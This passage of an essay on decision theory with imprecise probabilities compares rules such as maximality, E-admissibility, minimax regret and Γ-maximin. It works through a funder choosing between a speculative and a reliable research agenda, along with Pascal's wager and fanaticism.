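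The fourth co-author, Isaac Levi, had earlier made a case for E-admissibility that doesn't rely on mixtures. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, imagines someone who may bet on a hypothesis, bet against it, or abstain. Either bet wins 55 or loses 45. If the hypothesis has probability $x$, the bets are worth $100x - 45$ and $55 - 100x$. These values add up to 10, so at least one bet is worth 5 or more, and abstaining is never best. If each bet instead wins 45 or loses 55, abstaining is best whenever $x$ is between 45 and 55 percent. E-admissibility therefore forbids abstaining in the first version and permits it in the second. Maximality permits it in both, because it depends only on which option in each pair is better, not on how much better it is.

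The same thing happens with M. If the safety test were worth 1.5 instead of 1, M would be the best of the three projects whenever $p$ is between 1.25 and 2.5 percent. Under maximality, M's standing against S and R would still be unchanged, even though the improvement seems relevant.

Levi adds that even people who believe there is one right probability, but can't identify it, should avoid an option like M, since it is the wrong choice whichever probability is right. But people who insure a house for half its value may be acting sensibly, even though they know that either full cover or none will turn out to have been better. The stronger objection to M is that dividing the grant is better on every function, which matters only if the funder can divide it. Levi doesn't think we can assume this, because he regards decisions in which every mixture is available as the exception. He points out that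 if mixtures were always available, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options.

### Thornley's prize essay

In August 2026 an online competition asked for criticisms of Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that we understand the possible consequences of our actions too coarsely for anyone to be justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition drew 76 essays, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize.

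Thornley calls an action nowhere-optimal if it is not best on any function in the set, as M is. An action is somewhere-uniquely-optimal if it alone is best on at least one function, as S and R each are.

1. Some mixture of actions unanimously dominates any nowhere-optimal action.
2. If one action unanimously dominates another, we are justified in preferring it.
3. So we are justified in preferring something to every nowhere-optimal action, even if we can't identify the mixture.
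4. If an action is somewhere-uniquely-optimal, every alternative is worse than it on some function, so we are not justified in preferring any alternative to it.

Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal action and permissible to choose a somewhere-uniquely-optimal one. To find a permissible action, a funder can ask what probabilities they would name if forced to, and then maximise expected value using those. A funder who would name 3 percent can fund S, and one who would name 1 percent can fund R. This resembles ordinary expected value maximisation, except that the funder needn't believe the number and may use another for the next grant.

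To identify nowhere-optimal actions, the essay also proposes asking whether reflecting on your present evidence could make an action look better than slightly different versions of it. Unless $p$ is exactly 2 percent, moving a little money towards one of S or R, depending on $p$, would improve the 40/60 division. If $p$ is exactly 2 percent, every division is worth 2, so the 40/60 division ties for best but is never uniquely best. Thornley's rule doesn't settle whether such actions are permitted. Oddly, then, the division that gives the funder a reason to reject M isn't clearly permitted itself. In practice, the first part of a grant often does more good than the last, which would make some divisions uniquely best for some values of $p$.

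The judges were DiGiovanni, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, and the essays did not change their minds much. Clifton's main objection is that being best on one function is "a very thin form of support", and he is reluctant to let it override other moral views. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI lab might be best on one function but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Thornley replies that the rule covers only reasons based on an action's consequences, so someone who also gives weight to other moral views may permissibly choose an action that the rule forbids. The objection is also less serious for S than for the lab job, because S can't do harm and at worst the funder gives up a return of 2 for one of 0.1.

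Clifton also doubts that anyone can tell which actions are optimal under at least one probability function, since real life offers an enormous number of slightly different actions. Thornley answers that if the number is finite, each probability function must have at least one best action, and that extreme actions such as giving away all your money are the easiest to identify. The problem is smaller for a funder with a short list of applicants than for a person deciding how to live.

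A harder objection concerns lotteries. Suppose S needs the whole grant, so the funder decides to draw lots, with a 40 percent chance of funding S and a 60 percent chance of funding R. Before the draw, this plan is worth $1.2 + 40p$ and beats M on every function. But if S wins, the funder must choose between S and M, and S is better on some functions and worse on others. The same is true of R if R wins. The funder therefore knows before the draw that, whatever the result, they will not prefer acting on it to choosing M. Clifton doubts that anyone has to prefer a plan like this.

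Thornley replies that rejecting the plan means giving up one of the argument's premises, each of which is hard to deny. Fairness can also make a lottery better than a direct choice, as when two people have equal claims to a benefit that only one can have. But a lottery of that kind has some value in itself, which doesn't help a funder who cares only about the research. Dividing the money avoids the problem because the funder never has to stick to the plan later. The case against M is therefore strong when the grant can be divided, but open to doubt when it can't.

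### Mogensen's defence of maximality

Almost everyone accepts that the funder should prefer S to R if S has the higher expected value on every function. Mogensen argues that the funder should prefer S only in that case. He compares this with a theory of vague language on which "he is bald" is true of someone if it is true on every acceptable way of making "bald" precise. Similarly, the funder prefers S to R if S has the higher expected value on every acceptable way of making the odds precise. If S has the higher expected value on some and the lower on others, the funder has no preference between them, and maximality permits either.

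Mogensen also argues that maximality allows the choices most people made in Ellsberg's urn problem, bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. He says E-admissibility doesn't fit these preferences, because no single probability function gives both I a higher expected value than II and IV a higher one than III. But E-admissibility permits these choices too. If the two choices are separate, it permits bet I in one and bet IV in the other, because it always agrees with maximality when there are only two options, as Mogensen notes. The rules can disagree only if the two choices are combined into one choice between four pairs of bets. Even then, E-admissibility permits taking I and IV together, because all four pairs have an expected value of $100 if black and yellow are equally likely.

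His other argument against E-admissibility is that it treats M inconsistently. It permits M when the only alternative is S, and when the only alternative is R, but forbids M when all three are available. The philosopher Seamus Bradley also counts this against the rule in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. In his example of the requirement it breaks, someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should choose steak when all three are on the menu.

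Unlike a diner, who can't combine fish and chicken into something better than steak, a funder can sometimes combine S and R into something better than M. Adding S to a menu that contains M and R then gives the funder a good reason to reject M, because it makes that better division possible. If the funder can't combine S and R this way, the comparison with the diner holds and M is defensible. It therefore makes sense for the funder to list every division of the money that is really possible and apply maximality to the whole list, which excludes M only if something on the list is better.

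Mogensen concedes that maximality permits options that are best on no probability function, and that it lets a person refuse both of Elga's bets and so pass up a certain gain. But he knows of no rule that is better overall, and argues that we therefore can't rule maximality out. He uses maximality to question how altruists rank charities, including those that work on AI risk, though he is inclined to believe the usual rankings are correct.

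### Does the rule permit too much?

S is worth anywhere from 0.1 to 10, so maximality lets the funder turn down a certain 9.9 to fund S, or turn down S for a certain 0.11. Few people would call both choices reasonable, and a funder looking for advice might feel that the rule gives no guidance.

Bradley gives a similar example with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny extra sum whatever happens. The second bet is better only if the coin is almost certain to land heads or almost certain to land tails, but maximality permits it. Bradley finds this unfortunate and concludes that maximality is perhaps too permissive. Switching to E-admissibility would not solve the problem, because it also permits the second bet.

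The rule is also sensitive to outliers, as Magnus Vinding argued in an essay that shared second prize in the 2026 competition. If S yields 3,000, maximality requires the funder to choose it over R, but a single extra adviser who says 0.05 percent makes R permissible. Vinding would rather have degrees of preference than a yes-or-no verdict that can change so abruptly. Mogensen agreed that the worry is important but was unsure how to interpret the degrees. The outlier does less damage here than under Γ-maximin, where the same adviser would force the funder to reject S.

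Defenders can reply that the rule was never meant to settle every choice. Bradley proposes treating it as a necessary but not sufficient condition on rational choice. He gives the example of a vegetarian who rules out every meat dish on a menu but still has to pick from the remaining dishes, which are not all equally good. S and R are not equally good either, because a slightly better version of R would exclude R but not S.

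Troffaes notes that as better evidence narrows the set of probabilities, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit fewer options. If the funder learned that $p$ was at least 3 percent, all three would require S. Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even for someone who knows nothing, which makes it more decisive but doesn't show the funder how little evidence supports the choice.

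Where the rule permits both grants, the funder may choose between them for other reasons. The payoffs of 100 and 2 already include everything the funder values about the results, so these reasons must concern something else. A foundation may have promised to support a group, owe applicants equal treatment, or have a charter that directs it towards neglected ideas. Such reasons are respectable and often sufficient, but they would also be enough to justify R, so a group that wants funding for S can't use maximality to show that a foundation was wrong to refuse.

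Levi suggests that a funder may adopt a second criterion for choosing among the E-admissible options. The familiar one compares their lowest expected values, which favours R. He denies that this amounts to pessimism about the odds, because the funder has already used all its beliefs about probability and is now expressing its aims. This criterion is optional, and a foundation that exists to back long shots could instead compare the highest expected values and fund S. As with the choice of α, the evidence doesn't determine which criterion to use.

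Under Levi's two-stage method, an applicant who gets nothing can also change who gets funded. In an example of Bradley's, one bet pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the alternative is a sure £3. Both are E-admissible for a coin of unknown bias, and the sure £3 has the higher minimum, so the method selects it. If a third bet is added that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails, the sure £3 is no longer best for any bias, so E-admissibility excludes it. Of the two remaining bets, the £10 bet has the higher minimum, so the method now selects that one. A foundation that used this method would have trouble explaining such a change to the applicant who had been ahead.

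### Keeping the status quo

Permissive rules have another problem in a sequence of choices. Suppose a foundation has committed its money to a project worth 9.9 for certain. It may switch to S, because S is worth 10 on the most optimistic function. Later it may switch from S to a project worth 0.11 for certain, because S is worth only 0.1 on the most pessimistic function. Maximality permits each switch, yet together they take the foundation from 9.9 to 0.11. Schervish and colleagues prove that a person can't suffer a sure loss by combining bets that the rule requires them to take, but the rule permits these switches without requiring them.

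The economist Truman Bewley's remedy, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, is to assume inertia, meaning that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. He still counts one option as preferable only if it wins on every function, so the foundation in the example would keep the project worth 9.9, because S doesn't beat it on all of them. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), a discussion of Bewley's theory published by Australia's central bank, explains that he introduced inertia to prevent inconsistent series of decisions of this kind.

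Under inertia, a funder that supports R by default rejects S, even though choosing S is permitted, because S doesn't beat R on every function. The funder would switch only if the payoff of S exceeded 2,000, which is the same threshold as under Γ-maximin but for a different reason. If the funder already supports S, it switches to R only if the payoff of S is below 20. For any payoff between 20 and 2,000, the grant stays with whichever project had it before.

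The answer therefore depends on what the status quo is. "Not funding S" could mean that the money goes to R, stays in the bank for later grants, or goes unused. S can't do harm and is worth at least 0.1, so it beats leaving the money unused on every function, and a funder with no other use for the money should fund S even under Bewley's rule. If money in the bank will eventually pay for projects like R, saving it is worth about 2, and the funder should turn S down.

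Committees are likely to be even more cautious. In *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, Bewley applies the theory to innovation and argues that people's reluctance to take on new risks they can't evaluate is compounded when they must take them on together. Suppose one trustee's estimates for S run from 0.1 to 3 percent and another's from 3 to 10 percent. Acting alone, the second trustee would move the money from R to S, because S is worth at least 3 on all her estimates. If both must agree, the money stays in R, because S doesn't beat R on all of the first trustee's estimates.

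This need not stop all speculative work, because the people who propose it often have narrower and more hopeful estimates than its funders. Gans, in *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, applies Bewley's model to start-ups and finds that the main predictions of theories with precise probabilities, including those about experimentation and venture financing, still hold. He keeps the assumption that entrepreneurs have stronger prior beliefs. A researcher whose estimates run from 3 to 10 percent may well leave a secure job to work on S. But if the agenda needs outside money, the funder's wider range still determines whether it gets any.

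Inertia is a sensible safeguard against wasteful switching, but it is a weak reason to reject S in a single decision, because being first gives a project no extra value. It also disadvantages new agendas in particular, since an old agenda with equally unclear odds keeps its grant. A foundation could use Bewley's rule without this bias by setting aside a budget for speculative work before it sees any proposals. Funding such work would then be the status quo, and R would be funded from that budget only if it did better on every function.

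## Rules that rank without unanimity: regret, midpoints and degrees of preference

Under Bewley's rule, money moves to a new agenda only if the agenda is better on every function, so the burden of proof falls on the new agenda. Many public bodies similarly keep an established policy until they have strong evidence for a replacement. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski points out that a planner can err by adopting an innovation that is worse than the established policy or by keeping the policy when the innovation is better. The usual practice gives more weight to the first mistake, and Manski sees no intrinsic reason for that.

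### Minimax regret

Manski prefers minimax regret, a rule that Savage proposed in 1951. On each probability function, an option's regret is the amount by which its expected value falls short of the best available option's:

$$\text{regret}_p(f) = \max_{g \in A} E_p(g) - E_p(f).$$

The funder finds each option's largest regret over the set of probabilities, and chooses the option for which it is smallest. Regret here means a shortfall in value, whether or not anyone would feel sorry afterwards.

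If $p$ is 0.1 percent, S is worth 0.1 and R is worth 2, so a funder who chose S falls short by 1.9. If $p$ is 10 percent, a funder who chose R falls short by 8. These are the largest shortfalls for each project, so a funder who minimizes the largest possible shortfall chooses S.

Γ-maximin also guards against a worst case, but it compares only the lowest expected values, 0.1 and 2, and doesn't account for what the funder would lose by choosing R if the optimists were right. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends minimax regret because a choice with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal across all states".

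The funder calculates regret from expected values, which matters because regret calculated from final outcomes would ignore the probability that S succeeds. Choosing R falls short by 98 if S succeeds, and choosing S falls short by 2 if S fails. Someone who compared only these shortfalls would back S even if everyone agreed that its chance of success was one in a million.

Minimax regret gives sensible answers in some cases where maximality permits too much. It selects a guaranteed 9.9 over S, and S over a guaranteed 0.11. In Bradley's example of a coin of unknown bias, it selects the £1 bet on a single head over the bet on ten heads in a row, because the expected value of the single-head bet can fall short by only the tiny extra sum, while that of the ten-heads bet can fall short by about 70 pence. Bradley thinks the rule deserves more attention, although he warns that it can take a lot of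 computation.

### Dividing the grant

Suppose the funder can divide the money and gives a share $s$ to S. The divided grant is worth $100ps + 2(1-s)$. If $p$ is 0.1 percent, it falls short of R by $1.9s$, and if $p$ is 10 percent, it falls short of S by $8(1-s)$. A larger share for S increases the first shortfall and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

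$$1.9s = 8(1-s), \qquad s = \frac{8}{9.9} \approx 0.81.$$

The funder gives about 81 percent to S and 19 percent to R, and can fall short by at most 1.54.

Manski derives the general formula for a planner who knows that the established policy is worth $W$, and knows only that the innovation is worth between $L$ and $U$. The innovation's share is

$$\frac{U - W}{U - L},$$

which is the fraction of its range that lies above $W$. S has a range 9.9 units long, of which 8 units lie above the value of R.

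To show why a planner might want to divide, Manski imagines a fatal disease about to infect a whole community. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, they all live or all die. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either plan. Minimax regret requires a division whenever it is unclear which treatment is better. A planner who maximises expected value with a single probability function, and counts every life equally, would give everyone the same treatment unless the two had equal expected value.

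When the alternative is an established policy of known value $W$, Γ-maximin gives the innovation nothing if its worst case is below $W$. More evidence may not change this. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that in the problems it studies, where even unlimited data might not reveal the better treatment, maximin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data.

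People have objected to Manski's proposal because it treats patients with the same condition differently. That objection is weaker when the funder divides money between research projects. But the 81/19 division, like the 40/60 division considered earlier, is not uniquely best on any probability function. Thornley's rule therefore doesn't clearly permit it, though it does permit funding S alone.

The result also depends on measuring shortfalls by subtraction rather than by ratio. S could be worth as little as a twentieth of R, while R would be worth at least a fifth of S. A funder who wanted to limit the worst ratio would therefore choose R or, if the grant could be divided, give S only 46 percent. Manski's formula for a planner whose welfare is the logarithm of the average benefit gives the same share. Subtraction suits the running example better because the payoffs are in units of value,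 and a funder who counts those units should mind losing 8 of them more than losing 1.9.

A new applicant can change the choice between S and R. Suppose a rival agenda, T, rests on the opposite assumptions from S, so that its expected value falls steadily from 9 when $p$ is 0.1 percent to 0 when $p$ is 10 percent. The most that each option can fall short of the best one is now 8.9 for S, 10 for T and 8 for R. If the grant is indivisible, the rule gives it to R, although it chose S over R before T applied. R is no better compared with S than it was before, even though T's application made choosing S a bigger potential mistake. Dividing the money avoids this switch to R in this example, because the rule then gives about 53 percent to S, the rest to T, and nothing to R.

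### The midpoint rule

A simpler rule compares the midpoints of the expected-value ranges. S has a midpoint of 5.05 and R is worth 2, so the funder chooses S. This is α-maximin with an α of one half. When one option has a precise expected value $W$ and the other ranges from $L$ to $U$, the midpoint rule agrees with minimax regret, because $U - W$ is greater than $W - L$ exactly when $(U+L)/2$ is greater than $W$.

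One argument for the midpoint is that it favours neither end of the range. It also minimises the largest possible error. If the funder values S at 5.05, the estimate can't be more than 4.95 away from any expected value in the range. Unlike an average over the range, the midpoint stays the same whether the funder thinks in terms of chances of success or of the number of agendas needed per success, because S is worth between 0.1 and 10 either way.

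Yet 5.05 is also the value of S when every $p$ in the range gets equal weight, the most favorable to S of the four ways of averaging considered earlier. A funder who adopted a set of probabilities because no weighting seemed justified would be choosing as if equal weighting were correct.

### Vinding's degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding's prize essay proposes that preferences should come in degrees. Vinding keeps the principle that a funder should fully prefer an option that unanimously dominates. If neither option dominates, the essay suggests measuring the preference for $f$ over $g$ by

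$$\frac{\text{midpoint of } f - \text{midpoint of } g}{\text{half-width of } f + \text{half-width of } g}.$$

For S over R this is $(5.05 - 2)/(4.95 + 0)$, or about 0.62, where 1 would be a full preference for S and −1 a full preference for R. When one option has a range of values and the alternative has a single value inside that range, the index is the fraction of the range above that value minus the fraction below it. So 0.62 is the 81 percent that minimax regret gives to S minus the 19 percent it gives to R. Vinding offers the formula only as a simple example, and thinks the case for degrees of preference doesn't depend on it.

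The case begins with the fact that maximality lets a single function veto a preference. Vinding imagines people who face a lifetime of torture. You can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect lies somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. If the expected effect is an extra nanosecond under just one function in the set, maximality permits you to do nothing. Vinding finds this very implausible, and it is hard to disagree. The index, by contrast, gives an almost full preference for acting.

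Under maximality, a small piece of evidence can also change the verdict too much, after much larger ones have changed nothing. In the earlier case where S yields 3,000, the extra adviser's estimate of 0.05 percent removes the preference for S completely, while Vinding's index would fall only from 1 to about 0.997. Evidence that raised the lowest estimate fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.05 percent, would not have changed maximality's verdict. Vinding adds that the ends of the range are usually vague, so under maximality it may also be vague whether the funder has a preference.

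In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Mogensen doubts these degrees because maximality is meant to answer whether one option should be weakly preferred to another, which looks like a yes-or-no question. One could deny this by allowing statements to be partly true, but Vinding's essay doesn't develop that idea. Vinding can say that the index measures how strongly the reasons favour S, which can vary. But a funder with one indivisible grant must then decide whether 0.62 is enough to fund S. If any positive number is enough, the funder is using the midpoint rule and would also fund S at 0.02. The degree matters more if the funder can divide the money or pay for further research, and Vinding suggests using it for both purposes.

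### What counts as background

Clifton objects that adding the same consequences to both options can reverse the index's ranking of them. This happens in the earlier example of research to prevent a catastrophe if the reliable alternative now adds 1 unit for certain.

If the funder counts only the difference each grant makes, the research's value ranges from 0.005 to 5, and it scores 0.60 higher than the alternative on the index. If the funder counts total outcomes, the range is −49.95 to −4.5 with the research and −49 to −4 with the alternative, and the alternative scores higher, though only by 0.02. The ranking reverses because total outcomes include the danger, which exists whichever grant the funder makes.

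Vinding answers that such reversals occur only where neither option dominates, and that background facts may properly affect what we expect from the total. The first point is true, but those are the cases where a funder needs the index. Minimax regret avoids the problem because adding the same amount to every option leaves the shortfalls unchanged. The research can fall short by at most 0.995 and the alternative by at most 4, so the funder chooses the research under either way of counting.

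Clifton would therefore look for a graded rule based on the midpoint of the differences between two options, rather than the difference between their midpoints. With only two options, such a rule gives the same ranking as minimax regret. With more, comparing them in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose three advisers give the following expected values to two new agendas, X and Y, and to R.

| Project | First adviser | Second adviser | Third adviser |
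|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |

X can be better than Y by 2 and worse by only 1, so X beats Y. By the same test, Y beats R and R beats X. Clifton isn't sure that degrees of preference have to avoid such cycles, but a funder with one grant still has to choose a project. Applying minimax regret to all three projects at once doesn't help, because each can fall short by 2. The ordinary midpoints of 1.5, 2.5 and 2 put Y first without a cycle, but ranking by midpoints may respond to irrelevant background. The funder therefore has to choose between accepting that risk and using a rule that may produce cycles.

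### Who sets the top of the range

Clifton mainly worries that the ends of our ranges are "hopelessly fuzzy", so that we couldn't say which of two actions the index favours. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for Vinding's criticism of maximality but shares Clifton's worry. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of an action, including kinds that nobody has thought of, he sees no reason to put the upper end further from zero than the lower end. Vinding accepts that some comparisons would remain unclear, but expects far fewer unclear comparisons than under maximality.

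The running example is easier than the choices DiGiovanni has in mind, because S can't do harm. S can be worse than R by at most 2, so only the upper end of the range for its probability of success matters much. The table keeps the lower end at 0.1 percent and varies the upper end.

| Highest chance of success | Midpoint value of S | Index for S over R | Undivided grant goes to | Share of a divided grant for S |
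|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.55 | −0.31 | R | 34% |
| 5% | 2.55 | 0.22 | S | 61% |
| 10% | 5.05 | 0.62 | S | 81% |
| 20% | 10.05 | 0.81 | S | 90% |

The undivided grant goes to S if the most optimistic credible estimate is above 3.9 percent. Whether that estimate is 5 or 20 percent doesn't change the choice, but it does change the split and the index a good deal.

As with α-maximin in general, the most pessimistic adviser hardly affects the result. Lowering the low end from 0.1 percent to zero would reduce the midpoint only to 5 and the index to 0.6. S therefore wins under all three rules only if at least one credible person puts the chance above 3.9 percent. If that person is the applicant, or the only one of twenty advisers to go above 3 percent, the funder has little reason to trust the result. A funder who would not let one pessimist block S should apply the same standard to a lone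 optimist, by removing the highest estimate and checking whether S still wins.

### Confidence and stakes

A funder who can't put weights on the estimates may still be more confident that $p$ is below 10 percent than that it is below 5. Vinding mentions adding such information to the set, and others have proposed rules that use it.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, propose that decision makers judge how reliable each probability function is, discard those that aren't reliable enough, and apply Γ-maximin to the rest. Bradley notes that this is the same as ordinary Γ-maximin if all the functions are equally reliable. For S, the rule gives the funder a principled way to ignore the adviser who said 0.1 percent, provided the funder really considers that estimate less reliable.

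Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, makes the number of probability functions depend on how much is at stake. He describes a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby crops. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the chance of the fumes reaching the fields is at most one in 100,000, and approves the factory. The factory is never built, and a company proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the land instead. The chance that its pollen reaches other farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate, which Hill thinks is reasonable because a more important decision requires more confidence in the beliefs behind it.

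To model this, Hill replaces the single set with a series of sets, each inside the next. The smaller sets contain estimates that the governor will use when little is at stake, and the larger ones also include estimates that he would take seriously only for an important decision. The stakes determine which set he uses, and he then applies Γ-maximin to that set to choose an option.

Hill gives the example of an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet wins \$10,000 on blue and loses \$1 million on red. If he trusts the advisers, its expected value is at least \$9,989.90, so he takes it. A large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. If he relies only on what he knows, its expected value could be as low as −\$100,000, so he declines. Taking the small bet but declining the large one violates Gilboa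 and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom, under which multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor shouldn't change the choice. Hill's weaker axiom still implies that raising the stakes can't make a bet more attractive compared with a sure amount.

The range of probabilities a funder considers could likewise depend on the size of the grant. Suppose the funder is fairly confident that $p$ is between 3 and 8 percent, but for an important decision would consider the whole range from 0.1 to 10 percent. With a tenth of the usual grant, S would be worth 10 if it succeeded and R would be worth 0.2. The funder uses the narrow range, on which S has an expected value of at least 0.3, and chooses S. With the full grant, the agenda and the evidence are the same, but the funder uses the wide range. The expected value of S is then only 0.1 in the worst case, against 2 for R, so the funder chooses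 R.

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) develops a related theory in which people have no settled preference when their confidence doesn't match the stakes. If the funder requires a preference to hold under every function in the relevant set, S must get the small grant, because it ranks higher under every function in the narrow set. The large grant could go to either project, because each ranks higher under some functions in the wide set.

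The stakes are hard to define. Hill's 2013 model measures them by an option's worst outcome, which for S is 0 at any size of grant, so the funder should use the same set for both grants. Hill also mentions other measures, such as the best outcome or the gap between best and worst. On either of those, the full grant for S has higher stakes than the small one, but a better payoff could then lead the funder to reject S. Suppose a small grant for S would pay 100 instead of 10, while R still paid 0.2. The funder would now have to use the wide set, on which S is worth only 0.1 in the worst case, less than R, and so would turn S down. Hill himself doubts that a person who measures stakes by the best outcome would have reason to be so pessimistic.

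The funder would do better to measure the stakes by what the money would otherwise achieve, which is 0.2 units for the small grant and 2 for the full one. Then a higher payoff for S can't count against S. But a supporter of S could ask for ten small grants instead of the full one, and each would pass. The funder would have to decide which grants to treat as a single decision.

Unlike the midpoint rule, these rules keep the most optimistic adviser from swaying the funder. Raising the high end from 10 to 20 percent changes neither grant, since Γ-maximin uses only the low end of whichever set applies. The funder also only has to rank estimates by confidence, whereas the smooth model requires numerical weights. But the small grant goes to S only because the narrow set starts at 3 percent. If it started at 1.5 percent, S could be worth as little as 0.15 against 0.2 for R, and the funder would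 refuse S even the small grant. So a funder who isn't confident enough to rule out 1.5 percent when making a small grant can't use these rules to justify funding S.

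## When the low end is zero or negative, and when the stakes are enormous

Under Hill's rules, the funder chooses S only if they can set the lowest estimates aside. Those estimates matter even more when the possible payoff is enormous. If the lowest chance of success is above zero, a large enough payoff makes S better than R on every probability function in the set, but if it is zero, no finite payoff does. If S might do harm, raising the stakes can count against it.

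### A floor above zero

The floor of a set is the lowest chance of success in it. In the running example the floor is 0.1 percent, and S beats R on every function once S's payoff exceeds 2,000. With a floor of $\varepsilon$, the payoff must exceed $2/\varepsilon$, so if the floor is one in a billion, the payoff must exceed two billion. Above that threshold, every rule considered so far requires funding S, because none of them permits rejecting an option that is better on every function.

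Imprecise probabilities therefore give no protection against arguments from tiny odds of vast payoffs. Greaves and MacAskill describe such a choice in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. You can save a thousand lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Now suppose the odds could be anything from one in a trillion to one in a million. Under the most pessimistic probability function, the gamble still saves a million lives in expectation, so even someone using Γ-maximin would take it.

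Philosophers call this willingness to gamble fanaticism. To avoid it, a funder has to change how they value gambles with known odds, and Greaves and MacAskill report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that this change has a consequence that is hard to accept. The argument uses a series of gambles that starts with a certain but modest benefit. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a much better prize, until the last offers a minute chance of something enormous. Anyone with transitive preferences who prefers the first gamble to the last must, at some step, refuse a tiny drop in probability no matter how much the prize improves. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively stay with expected value, though they consider fanaticism one of the most likely ways their own argument could fail.

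Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that work on AI risk involves odds this extreme. People wear helmets when cycling, though the risk of dying on a 35-mile ride is only about one in a million. They suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. But a $10,000 donation with a proportional effect would have a one-in-ten-billion chance, and they accept that odds this small may be a problem for an individual donor even if not for society.

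### A floor of exactly zero

Now suppose an adviser whom the funder can't dismiss thinks S has no chance of success. The table shows how large the payoff of S must be before each rule favors it over R.

| Rule | Floor of 0.1% | Floor of one in a million | Floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret or midpoint | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| α-maximin, α = 0.25 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| α-maximin, α = 0.1 | 183 | 200 | 200 |
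| Γ-maximin | 2,000 | 2 million | no finite payoff |
| Maximality or E-admissibility, to require S | 2,000 | 2 million | no finite payoff |

When the low end is zero, Γ-maximin gives S a value of 0 however much success would be worth, so it chooses R, which has a value of 2. Maximality and E-admissibility still permit S at any payoff of 20 or more, but never require it.

Applying Γ-maximin to total outcomes doesn't help. In the earlier example of research to prevent a catastrophe, the agenda's worst total was slightly better than the reliable project's. If the agenda's chance of success could be zero, its worst total becomes −50, compared with −49.98 for the reliable project, and the funder rejects the agenda however bad the catastrophe would be.

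A lot depends on the difference between one in a million and zero, which is odd because nobody could use a track record to distinguish them, and an adviser who says "no chance" may not have meant to choose between them. Philosophers have argued about whether a reasonable set of probabilities can include zero at all, mostly when discussing Pascal's wager.

### Pascal's wager with vague odds

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should try to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. The exact probability and the finite costs of belief then don't matter. Arguments for S from enormous stakes have the same structure, with a very large number in place of infinity.

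Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considers someone whose probability for God's existence is a range that includes zero. Pascal's conclusion is supposed to hold for every probability function except those of strict atheists, who give God's existence no chance. Hájek points out that the functions in one person's set can be treated like the opinions of different people, so a function that gives God's existence zero probability is as much a problem for Pascal as a real strict atheist. On that function, believing is worth only what believers have in a world without God, which may be less than what non-believers have. A funder whose range starts at zero is in the same position, since on one function in the set S is worth 0 and R is worth 2.

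Duncan (2003) replies in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* that a set of probabilities that includes zero is dogmatic. Under the usual rules for learning, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Duncan is not a believer, but would reconsider after hearing a booming voice and seeing a proof of an unsolved mathematical conjecture written in the sky. Someone whose range starts at zero could not raise its low end even then. If they will pay no more for a bet than its lowest expected value, they must refuse to spend even a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

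Duncan adds that a zero in the set blocks the wager only under some rules. Minimax regret and weighted averages of the best and worst cases still favour belief. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, tests five other rules, including Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility. All five require the wager if the range starts above zero, but if it starts at zero, only the rule that compares best cases clearly does. These results match the table for S.

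Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, agrees with Hájek that the wager fails for an agnostic whose range includes zero, but argues that no rational person has such a range for any contingent claim (one that could have been true or false). Many philosophers accept a similar principle for precise probabilities, called regularity. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, explains that a regular probability function gives zero only to contradictions. Supporters of regularity think it would be closed-minded to give zero to anything else.

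This seems right about most research agendas. An adviser who says that S can't succeed probably means that the chance is too small to bother with. A mathematical agenda may be a partial exception, because the theorem it needs could be false, and a false theorem is necessarily false. But an adviser who gave an unproved theorem no chance could not accept it even after seeing a proof, so Duncan's complaint still applies.

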